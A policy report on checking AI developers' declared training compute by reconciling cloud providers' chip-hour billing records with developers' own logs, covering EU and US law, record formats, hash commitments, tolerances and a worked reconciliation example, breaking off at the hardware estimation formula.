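# Matching the compute records of cloud providers and AI developers: what they can verify, and who should keep the second record

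## What are matching compute records, and what problem would they solve?

A company that trains a large AI model (the developer) may declare how much computation the training took, but outsiders have little to check that number against. Matching compute records are one possible remedy. The developer often rents its chips from another company (the provider), so the same hour of chip time can appear in both the provider's record of what it supplied and the developer's record of what it received. A third party (the verifier), such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body, could check whether the two records agree.

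Few developers declare how much compute they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of openness and found that only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute behind their model's final training run. Developers were most secretive about the models that outside estimates rank highest for compute. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but none in 2025. Nine of the 13 companies did name their compute provider, so an outsider who has no figure may still know whose records to ask for.

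Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently disclosed slightly more than most developers. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported a statement of 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. McCandlish conceded that publishing this had a competitive downside. Outsiders then guessed which models were above or below this figure. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes the rounds of training that follow the main one. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov estimated that several versions of Claude Opus were probably below 10²⁶, and that the wording allowed for the Mythos and Fable models to be above it. There is no particular reason to doubt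 McCandlish's statement, but readers outside the company cannot check it.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urges developers to publish the training compute of each model, since they already know it and could release it right away. This would help with the scarcity, but readers would still have to take each company's word for its figures. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that self-reporting may not always be reliable, because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. The incentive is clearest where a legal duty begins at a set amount of compute and a developer would rather stay below that amount.

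### The quantities involved

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, typically the addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures a total, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP per second measures a rate, like the car's speed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes the two because a threshold for training runs applies to the total, while a cap on how much capacity a customer may hold at one moment applies to the rate.

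Even a report of total compute needs to specify which work it counts. Wan and colleagues ask developers to report the compute for the final training run and, separately, the compute for that run plus the experiments leading up to it. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the compute used to build the model, and the second will be larger.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do many simple calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Each computer in a data centre may hold several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of these computers linked so that they can work on one task. A cloud provider owns or operates clusters and rents them out. It usually bills by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip allocated to a customer for one hour. Time when an allocated chip sits idle still counts, which is one reason chip-hours differ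 from FLOP.

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips achieve 34% of their peak speed. That comes to about 130 million chip-hours. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

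With that much at stake, both parties have commercial reasons to count carefully, regardless of what a regulator wants. Heim and colleagues found that providers already record which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours, because they bill on that basis, and that customers would find these records very hard or impossible to alter. The developer's records are less well documented. A company with invoices this large presumably keeps a log to check them against, but that is an inference, and it is unknown how detailed such logs are.

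Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. The same chips can do either, and a customer billed by the chip-hour pays for their time whichever work they do.

### One transfer, four entries

Suppose a provider supplies a developer with 1,000 chip-hours. A bookkeeper records a transfer like this with a debit to the account that receives the chip-hours and a credit to the account that gives them.

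When a provider supplies 1,000 chip-hours to a developer, it credits its stock of capacity, because the chip-hours have left it, and debits the developer's account, because the developer has received them. In its own books, the developer debits an account for compute received and credits the provider's account, because the compute came from the provider.

| Whose books | Debit (the account that receives) | Credit (the account that gives) |
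|---|---|---|
| Provider's | Developer's account: 1,000 | Stock of capacity: 1,000 |
| Developer's | Compute received: 1,000 | Provider's account: 1,000 |

No published proposal for overseeing compute appears to set out entries in this form. The example applies the ordinary rules of bookkeeping to chip time instead of money.

Each row of the table uses double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants developed in the Middle Ages and businesses still use. One firm writes both amounts, and they must be equal. This checks the firm's arithmetic, and it checks completeness only in the narrow sense that every entry must have a partner. If a clerk at the developer types 1,000 on one side and 100 on the other, the totals disagree and someone looks for the error. But if the developer decides to report only 600 of its 1,000 chip-hours, it can debit 600 and credit 600, and its books will balance. They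 would also balance if it left out the transfer entirely.

The provider recorded supplying 1,000 chip-hours to the developer, but the developer recorded receiving only 600 from the provider for the same transfer. To find the missing 400, someone has to check the provider's records. Mirrored ledgers are records of the same transfers that the giver and the receiver keep separately, so one firm's account can be checked against the other's. Accountants use the term reconciliation for comparing two records entry by entry and explaining every difference. A break is a difference beyond the agreed tolerance, or an entry with no match. A break of 400 chip-hours proves that at least one of the two records is wrong, but not which one.

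People often confuse the two ideas, partly because "double entry" sounds as if it involves two parties. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council adopted the *System of National Accounts 2025*, the international standard for compiling figures such as national income. In a draft chapter of that standard, the United Nations calls the debit and credit in one unit's own books "vertical" double entry. "Horizontal" double entry means that if unit A provides something to unit B, both units' accounts show it for the same amount. Using both produces quadruple entry, with four entries for one transaction, as in the table. The draft also requires the two sides to value, date and classify the item identically. Otherwise their totals will disagree even when everybody is honest, whether they are recording money or chip time.

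Checking a declaration of training compute requires matching records kept by two separate parties. A check that compares two numbers can still depend on a single firm. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, propose audits of the compute that providers supply. The provider uses its allocation logs and billing records to add up each customer's jobs, then compares the sum with the total chip-hours it billed. Both numbers come from the provider, so their agreement shows only that its records are consistent with each other. That is useful for Avellar and Grunewald's purpose, which is to enforce possible limits on what foreign cloud companies may supply to certain customers. But a provider could hide a sale by leaving it out of both numbers, though outside auditors might make that harder.

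Heim and colleagues describe something closer to mirrored ledgers. In their example, the developer tells the provider how it used its compute, the provider compares this account with the usage it observed, and any inconsistencies are passed on for investigation. Each firm gives its own account, but the provider both keeps one of the records and judges whether they match. Whether the same firm should do both is a separate question.

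Matching compute records are useful because the two parties have different incentives. A provider that expects payment by the hour has a reason to record every hour, while a developer hoping to stay under a threshold has a reason to record fewer. If their records still agree, that is some evidence that they are accurate. The evidence is weaker when the parties' interests coincide, and Heim and colleagues point out that some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company. A developer that runs its own data centres may be keeping both records itself.

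### Three claims a verifier may want checked

Verifying a developer's claim about how much compute it used to train a model means checking three things: how much chip time the provider supplied, how much of it went into that model, and whether the developer had other chip time that the records leave out. The sections that follow cover these in turn, after a look at the laws that require declarations.

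Matching records are most directly evidence of how much compute a provider supplied to a developer. If an independent provider and a developer both record 50 million chip-hours for the year, and their individual entries match, a verifier has good reason to believe that the provider supplied about that much.

A verifier can learn much less from that figure about any one model. Heim and colleagues use "compute budget" to mean the compute a customer has available over a period and can divide up as it likes. The same chips in the same weeks could carry out one large training run or several small ones, or serve a finished model to the public. Suppose the developer with 50 million chip-hours declares that it used 20 million on its new model. The matching records are consistent with that, but also with 45 million, because they give only an upper limit. Sometimes that is enough. If all the chips,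 running at full speed for every recorded hour, could not have performed 10²⁶ operations, then no model trained on that chip time alone used 10²⁶. When the limit is above the relevant threshold, the verifier needs evidence about what the chips were doing.

The verifier must also convert hours into operations, and honest parties can count operations differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that an operator describes as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the lower number excludes these repeats.

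Chip time outside the records is the hardest of the three to rule out, because two ledgers can match in every line and both omit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of providers' billing data: each provider sees only its own customers' use of its own machines, so the data do not cover chips that a developer owns or total its use across providers. A developer that rents from three companies could match its records perfectly with one company's without revealing its use of the other two. Avellar and Grunewald expect evaders to spread their work across providers in this way, and suggest that providers would need a shared platform for exchanging information, as banks have for detecting fraud.

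Ruling out hidden chip time requires proving a negative, which takes different evidence from the record of a transfer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that to prove it had never trained a model above some threshold, a developer would need to verify every workload it had run, show that none contributed to such a model, and show that the workloads together add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this kind of check compute accounting, in which the verifier measures a party's total compute use and checks that declared uses explain a high fraction of it, ideally all. Heim and colleagues use the same term for the more modest task of estimating how much compute a customer consumed. Under either definition, the total is only as accurate as the verifier's knowledge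 of which chips exist and who controls them.

The upper limit on a single model's compute also depends on that knowledge. If the developer with 50 million recorded chip-hours had another 30 million on its own machines, the true limit would be 80 million, and the two matching ledgers would not show the extra 30 million.

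## Which laws require developers to declare training compute, and who checks the figure?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report their training compute to a regulator. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but do not appear to require anyone to report the figure. In all four cases, the developer alone calculates it.

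### The EU threshold and the duty to notify

The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. In this report, that company is still the developer, and "provider" means the firm that rents out the chips.

*Article 51* of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total (European Commission's consolidated text, as of 27 July 2026). The model then counts as one with systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU market, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The Commission can change the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed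 to one, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations does not show whether they passed the EU threshold, which is ten times lower.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may learn this before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that developers allocate compute well ahead of a large run and should therefore estimate the total in advance. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring the compute it actually uses. The notification should state the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The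 guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Although compute is reported to two significant figures, the Commission expects less precision than that. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, without notifying anyone. A second record might reveal an overrun of that size, but it would not show that the developer had lied.

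The guidelines also define what belongs in the total. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Evaluations, failed experiments and calculations that chips repeat to save memory do not count. In the earlier example of a run that took 10²⁵ operations by one count and 1.5 × 10²⁵ by another, the developer would declare the lower number. A provider bills for the chip time used for all of this work, so its records will not match the legal total until someone subtracts the excluded compute.

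Developers of smaller models have a weaker duty. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The developer that estimated 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore normally still need to document that figure.

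The authorities receive these figures in confidence. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the compute used to train each one. So the scarcity of public figures that Wan and colleagues found is not evidence that the Commission lacks them.

### What the Commission can check

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission says in an online answer, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*,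 that it would first hold technical discussions with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a model's developer for its documentation, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance, and an incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine. The article does not mention cloud companies. Some of them also develop models, but a request to one of those would cover its own models, not its customers'. The Commission could presumably ask a developer for its cloud invoices. The cloud provider issues these, but the developer whose figure is in doubt would be the one handing them over, and it could leave out a supplier's invoices.

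A developer's own figures can still be checked against each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests asking for two estimates of the same training run, one based on the hardware and the other on the size of the model and its training data. An implausibly large gap would be evidence of under-reporting. The study considers this check highly feasible under existing powers, but concedes that it would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates.

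They also suggest that the regulator estimate compute itself from energy use, perhaps using the figure in the developer's documentation. However, Annex XI allows a developer that does not know its energy consumption to base that figure on its compute. An energy figure produced this way will agree with the declared compute even if the declaration is false. The Commission could address this by using its Article 53 power to prescribe how developers measure and calculate both quantities.

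These checks also require staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Erben and colleagues had warned that, on aggressive projections, hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations by 2026. A 36-person unit is unlikely to reconstruct the compute of each one.

### The American states

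California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and use the same threshold. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Illinois law as largely similar to the other two. Developers must publish a framework for managing risks, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. The heaviest duties fall on developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year.

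None of the three laws appears to require a developer to file a compute figure. In California, a transparency report must include details such as the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists much the same items for Illinois. Each developer works out for itself whether a model is above the threshold. If it concludes that the model is below the threshold, it does not have to publish a report on that model, and nobody else receives a figure they could dispute. A state attorney general could presumably demand the records in an investigation, but something other than a filed figure would have to prompt it.

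Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must commission one every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Under the law, auditors are screened for competence and conflicts of interest. DLA Piper (2026) adds that auditors must have access to all necessary materials, which might well include compute records.

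Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the auditors' task as checking compliance with the law's framework requirements. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, published before the governor signed the bill, lists what they assess: whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. An auditor might come across a false compute figure while doing this, but checking the figure does not seem to be part of the job. The audits also apply only to developers that already count as large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly put all its models below 10²⁶ operations would not hire an auditor.

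### Federal duties that did not last

For a time, the US federal government planned to collect information from both developers and cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on their training of the most powerful models, provisionally defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, and its location. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report that training to the Secretary of Commerce.

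President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had not yet finalised its September 2024 proposal to make the reports on training and clusters quarterly. Its January 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers was also based on a January 2021 cybersecurity order, so the revocation did not by itself end that proposal, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

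Even if fully implemented, these duties would rarely have produced two records of the same training run. American developers would have reported their own runs, while cloud companies would have reported those of foreign customers. The cluster reports would have shown how much capacity existed and where, but not who used it or for how long.

The Remote Access Security Act could bring cloud companies back under federal oversight. It would allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, to regulate remote access to advanced chips where national security or foreign policy is at stake. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the bill was still before Congress in July 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passes, any duty to report a customer's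 compute would need further rules.

### Two proposals to use providers' records

Erben and colleagues propose that the EU compare developers' declarations with information from cloud companies. Those companies would tell the regulator what type of work a customer ran and how large it was, mostly from data they already hold. Access to tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for long enough would itself suggest a large training run. To estimate its size, the regulator could multiply the chips' peak speed by the time available and an assumed utilisation rate, or use data on the cluster's activity. Either method gives only an upper bound. Erben and colleagues also accept that split workloads and close ties between the developer and the cloud company would weaken the check.

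According to the study, the approach is technically feasible but legally harder. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The AI Act covers foreign developers because they place their models on the EU market, but a foreign firm that only rented out the chips may have placed nothing there. The EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments, such as the US government.

Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary route, in which the regulator encourages developers to request their cloud data as proof of compliance and cloud companies remain free to refuse. This avoids the problem of jurisdiction because the request comes from the customer. But it is weakest against the developers that most need checking, since a developer with something to hide could decline to ask, or ask only the provider whose records support its figure. A missing record would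 also prove little, because the cloud company might have refused to provide it.

Avellar and Grunewald propose compulsory "compute provisioning audits" for foreign cloud companies. The provider would first gather its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, linked to each customer's identifier. It would then calculate each customer's compute, using a default utilisation or power data if it could not measure utilisation directly. Next, it would add up each customer's jobs and cross-check them against billed chip-hours. Finally, twice a year, it would report each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with supporting records.

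They judge the method's effectiveness to be "Medium", without having tested it, meaning that it offers meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They rate a simpler check, comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, as "Low". They also class the audits as "Novel", because nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls, and as relatively invasive, so they suggest auditing only large customers in high-risk jurisdictions.

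The twice-yearly reports would give an authority a total for each customer from the company that supplied the chips, which is close to the second record. But the audit does not include the customer's own figure, so the authority would have nothing to reconcile that total with. An audit with this scope also would not cover an American developer renting from an American cloud company. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, and the accreditation system for auditors did not exist.

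No law in force in the EU or the United States appears to require cloud providers to report the chip time they supply so that an authority can compare it with the developer's declaration. The EU comes closest because it already receives the declarations. It would still need a way to get cloud providers' records without relying on developers, including records from companies outside its jurisdiction.

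## What would each side record, and how would the entries be matched?

A regulator with the legal power to obtain both firms' records would find much of what it needs already there, because providers bill for chip time and developers have to allocate their chips among projects. But the two firms keep these records for different purposes, so they may not count the same thing over the same period. The firms need a common format for their entries before anyone can compare them, and neither firm should be able to adjust its record to match the other's.

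### What providers hold

Heim and colleagues sort providers' data into five categories and judge how easily a customer could falsify each. They drew on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it, potentially |
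| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster-level measurements | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Only by changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node-level measurements | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some do | Only by changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, and they normally cannot see it | Not rated |

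The ratings cover only customers. Because the provider generates the billing data, they are hard for a customer to alter, but the provider could alter them.

The identity data is weak, so if a developer rents chips through a company with another name, nobody will match the provider's billing records to the developer, even though the records are accurate. For customers this large, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company and its ultimate owners.

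The level of detail in billing data depends on the contract. Providers bill for on-demand nodes in units of seconds to hours, and for reserved nodes in units of days to months. No major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. For a long reservation, the billing record may contain little more than the number of chips and days in the contract. That is good evidence of what the provider made available, but weak evidence that every chip was working.

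### What developers hold

A developer's invoices are the easiest of its records to obtain but the least useful here, because the provider wrote them. The FinOps Foundation's *Verify accuracy of provider invoices* explains how a customer can add up the costs in its billing data and compare the total with the invoice, but the provider normally supplies both. (FinOps is the practice of managing cloud spending.) The check also compares costs, which a discount can change without changing the number of hours used.

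The developer's best independent record is probably the log of its job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to waiting jobs. Slurm, a scheduler common on large clusters, can log who submitted each job, which account to charge, which nodes the job occupied, and when it started and ended. The developer runs the scheduler, so it can produce this log without the provider's help, but it could also edit the log. The log may also omit work that engineers run outside the scheduler, and it does not count chips waiting for a job.

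Training logs are more detailed still, typically recording how much data a model has processed, how its errors are falling, and when the run stopped and restarted. They contain less information about chip time than the scheduler's records, but they can help match jobs to models.

### A minimal entry

No published proposal appears to define a record entry for matching a provider's count of chip time against a developer's. The closest existing format is FOCUS, an open standard for billing data from cloud companies and other technology suppliers. Employees of Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft sit on its steering committee. A shared format would also help a verifier add up one developer's use across several providers, and Heim and colleagues consider standard reporting crucial for catching developers that split their work among them.

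The seven fields below are a proposal based on what a verifier would need to pair two entries and explain any differences between them. The last column shows how much of each field the FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification v1.4* (2026) already supplies.

| Field | Who records it | Nearest FOCUS data |
|---|---|---|
| Contract number | Both | Contract identifier, if the provider supports contract commitments |
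| Cluster | Both | No specific field; region and resource identifier come closest |
| Chip type and count | Both | Number of GPUs and instance type, recommended but not required |
| Start and end time | Both | Start and end of the charge period, required |
| Chip-hours | Both | Quantity consumed, in a unit the provider chooses |
| Credits for failed hardware | Both | Refunds and corrections, with no field for the cause |
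| Project charged | Developer only | Sub-accounts and the customer's own tags |

FOCUS therefore covers most of an entry, but a verifier would have to convert some of the data. A provider might record 24 hours' use of a machine with eight GPUs, which the verifier would convert to 192 chip-hours. The verifier would also need a list of the chips in each product, because the instance type is a commercial name, such as "NC24rs_v3".

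A billing record may not show how many chip-hours a credit represents. If a provider refunds a customer after closing the billing period, FOCUS allows it to leave the quantity blank, so the record may show the refund but no hours. Compensation for an outage may also be a percentage of the bill, which need not correspond to the time lost. Each credit entry should therefore state the chip-hours lost, the nodes affected and the times of the failure. FOCUS allows custom columns, so providers could add these details, along with the cluster and the chip model, without waiting for a new version of the standard.

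The project field belongs only in the developer's record. The provider cannot check it, and the developer may not want the provider to know how it divides its chips among models. Only the verifier would need to see it.

### Preparing the records

The procedure below adapts ordinary account reconciliation to chip time and adds a step from cryptography. In an invented example, a provider rents 50,000 chips to a developer for 90 days, from 1 January through 31 March 2027 (UTC). The provider records 108.0 million chip-hours (50,000 × 90 × 24), while the developer records 106.5 million.

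The firms should first agree on what they are counting. Chip-hours include idle time, so both firms should count it. The firms also need rules for part-hours and a cut-off time that determines which period an entry belongs to. In FOCUS, a period includes its starting moment but excludes its end, so no hour can fall into two periods.

A provider may also learn of some usage late. FOCUS deals with this by marking each billing period as open while entries can still change, and as closed once the provider has issued all the invoices it expects to. Later corrections normally go into the next open period. A provider may reopen a closed period only if the customer requests or approves it. This rule suits billing disputes, but under a verification scheme it would let the two firms revise a finished record together, so reopening should also require the verifier's approval.

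Next, each firm should commit to its record before seeing the other's. It adds a long random number to its file, then runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the file would produce a different fingerprint, and the random number prevents anyone from discovering the contents by testing likely totals. The firm sends the fingerprint to the verifier. Once the verifier has both fingerprints, the firms hand over their files, and the verifier recalculates the fingerprints to confirm that neither file has changed.

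Each side commits to its record before seeing the other's so that neither can copy. If the provider's file accidentally left out a small cluster, a developer that had seen the file could leave out the same cluster, and the two records would match. Having to commit first means the developer doesn't know which omissions would go unnoticed. The rule also makes it harder for the provider to adjust its figures to agree with those of a valuable customer, as it might otherwise do.

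If the provider bills monthly, the developer learns the provider's count long before a quarterly reconciliation and could adjust its own record to match. Both firms should therefore commit to their figures more often than the provider bills, perhaps every day, and submit later corrections as separate entries instead of replacing the originals. Even then, a developer with a reserved cluster can get most of the information in the bill from its contract. Daily commitments are more useful for on-demand use, where the contract does not state the total. They do not stop the two firms from agreeing on false figures in advance.

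### Matching the entries

The verifier can now match the two files by contract number, cluster, chip type and date, though not line by line. At eight chips per node, the provider's 50,000 chips occupy 6,250 nodes, and hourly entries for each node would fill 13.5 million lines over 90 days. The developer's scheduler might record a single job that ran on thousands of nodes for weeks. The verifier would have to split such jobs by date, then add up both files by cluster and day. If all the chips are in one cluster, this leaves 90 pairs of totals to compare. Comparing a single total for the quarter would be simpler, but double-counted hours in January could cancel out missing hours in March.

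Small differences are inevitable, so the verifier needs a tolerance. FOCUS has one for rounding differences between detailed cost data and an invoice:

Tolerance = the larger of 100 × *s* and 0.5 × √*n* × *s*

Here *s* is the smallest unit of the currency and *n* is the number of lines. The tolerance grows with the square root of *n* because random rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. For an invoice with a million lines, the tolerance is $5. In one of the specification's examples, a system that always rounds in the same direction produces a difference of $15 on an invoice of about $5 million, and the check fails.

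The same formula works for chip time if *s* is one chip-hour. With 13.5 million lines, the tolerance for the whole quarter would be about 1,800 chip-hours. The difference in the example is 1.5 million chip-hours, so rounding cannot explain it.

A percentage tolerance would be easier to administer but could hide much more. A tolerance of 1% would allow a difference of 1.08 million chip-hours, or 500 chips running for the full 90 days. A developer that knew the tolerance could leave out that much every quarter. It is safer to set the tolerance just wide enough for rounding and small clock errors, and to make the firms explain any larger difference.

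### Explaining the 1.5 million

In the example, the verifier finds two explanations that cover most of the difference.

| Millions of chip-hours | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 108.0 | 106.5 |
| Credit for failed hardware | −0.9 | |
| Hours recorded in the previous quarter | | +0.4 |
| After adjustment | 107.1 | 106.9 |

The 0.4 million is a cut-off error. The firms agreed to use UTC, but the developer's software started the quarter at midnight in California, eight hours later. It therefore assigned the first eight hours of the rental to the previous quarter, which for 50,000 chips is 400,000 chip-hours. In the daily comparison, this appears as one large break on 1 January. It is easy to check, because the missing hours should be in the file that the developer committed for the previous quarter. If they are not there either, the developer has left them out.

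The provider counted the 0.9 million chip-hours as supplied but later credited them because hardware had failed. The developer had already excluded them. The nodes and times in the provider's credit entries should match those of the outages in the developer's log.

Even if they do, the verifier should check whether the amount is plausible. According to Avellar and Grunewald, operators replace roughly nine in every 2,000 export-controlled chips each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a cluster of 50,000 would need about 55 replacements in 90 days. If each one put an eight-chip node out of action for a week, the loss would be about 74,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of the credit. Most of the 0.9 million would have to come from other faults, such as network, power or cooling failures, which can stop many chips at once. The figure is therefore possible, but the verifier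 should see the fault reports before accepting it, because the firms could otherwise use "failed hardware" as a label for hours they both wanted to remove.

That leaves 0.2 million chip-hours unexplained, or about 0.2% of the provider's total. If they all fall on one afternoon, the most likely cause is an outage or maintenance that one firm forgot to record, since the whole cluster would use 200,000 chip-hours in four hours. If the gap is about the same every day, it equals about 93 chips running throughout the quarter, which looks more like a project missing from the developer's log.

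At this point the verifier should escalate. It could ask both firms for their records of the nodes concerned, and ask the provider for any measurements of power or chip activity. A node draws considerably more power when working than when idle, so these measurements may show whether the nodes did real work during the missing hours. The provider could also be at fault, for example by billing for nodes it never delivered.

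If the firms cannot explain the gap by an agreed deadline, the verifier should carry forward the higher figure, 107.1 million. Otherwise a developer could lower its total by keeping poor records. The gap is small. Heim and colleagues' estimate for a run of 10²⁶ operations implies about 650 times as much chip time. A gap of this size would rarely affect whether a model is above a legal threshold, particularly in the EU, where developers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. It matters mainly because it may be a sign that other entries are missing.

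### Arrangements that are harder to match

The example assumes one provider, one developer and one kind of chip, all on a simple rental contract. Real arrangements are messier.

Reserved capacity often sits idle. The provider bills for the whole reservation, but a scheduler log counts only the chips that have jobs, so the two totals may differ by far more than 1.5 million chip-hours. FOCUS helps a little by separating the used and unused parts of a reservation, but providers typically treat a machine as used once the customer has started it, even if its chips are idle. The developer should therefore record every chip-hour it receives and enter idle time as a separate line. That line is an obvious place to hide a training run, so a verifier should compare large idle entries with the provider's node-level measurements.

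A developer may sublease, renting from a company that itself rents the machines from someone else. FOCUS has a field for the host, the company whose infrastructure the service runs on. But the seller has to name the host only if it already reveals the host to customers or lets them choose it. Otherwise the seller enters its own name. A verifier that collected records from both the seller and the host might then count the same chips twice.

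The remedy is to record each handover separately, with one entry from the giver and one from the receiver. This also works when the developer sublets chips. If it sublets 5,000 of its 50,000 chips for the full 90 days, its books should show 10.8 million chip-hours going out, and the subtenant's should show the same amount coming in. Without the subtenant's record, the verifier would have only the developer's word that somebody else used those chips.

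Some services charge by the token, a short piece of text, to run or fine-tune a model, so the bill lists tokens rather than chip-hours. This can matter for a declaration, because a developer might buy synthetic training data this way, and the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The provider knows which chips did the work, but those chips may have served many customers at once, so the provider uses its own formula to work out each customer's share. The developer can confirm the number of tokens but has no independent record of its share of the compute.

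Billing standards do not yet fully cover these services. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) reports that cloud billing frameworks were not designed for GPU clusters or charging by the token. FOCUS can already record quantities in tokens, and the FinOps Foundation (2026) plans to cover the economics of tokens more fully in version 1.5. That version was due in December 2026, but its contents were still under discussion in June, according to TechTarget (2026). Better token records would help customers compare prices, but would not necessarily show how much chip time each token used. For now, a verifier should list these purchases separately instead of converting them to chip-hours.

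Even when every hour matches, total chip-hours can misrepresent the amount of computing if the chips are of different generations. A newer chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an older one, so a developer could replace half its chips with a later model, record fewer chip-hours and still perform more operations. The firms may also disagree about what counts as one chip. AMD's MI250X, for example, is a single accelerator that appears to software as two GPUs, so a scheduler could log twice as many chips as the provider billed for. The verifier should define what counts as one chip for each chip model and keep a separate total for each type, at least until it converts the hours into operations.

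## How are matched chip-hours turned into an estimate of training compute?

Once a verifier has matched the two records, it knows how many hours of each type of chip the developer received, but legal thresholds are set in operations. One method estimates operations by multiplying the chips' time by their speed. Another multiplies the model's size by the amount of data it processed. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) let a developer use either method. Only the first uses chip-hours, so a verifier can compare the two results to check the developer's description of its model against the chip time it received.

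### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method uses this formula:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

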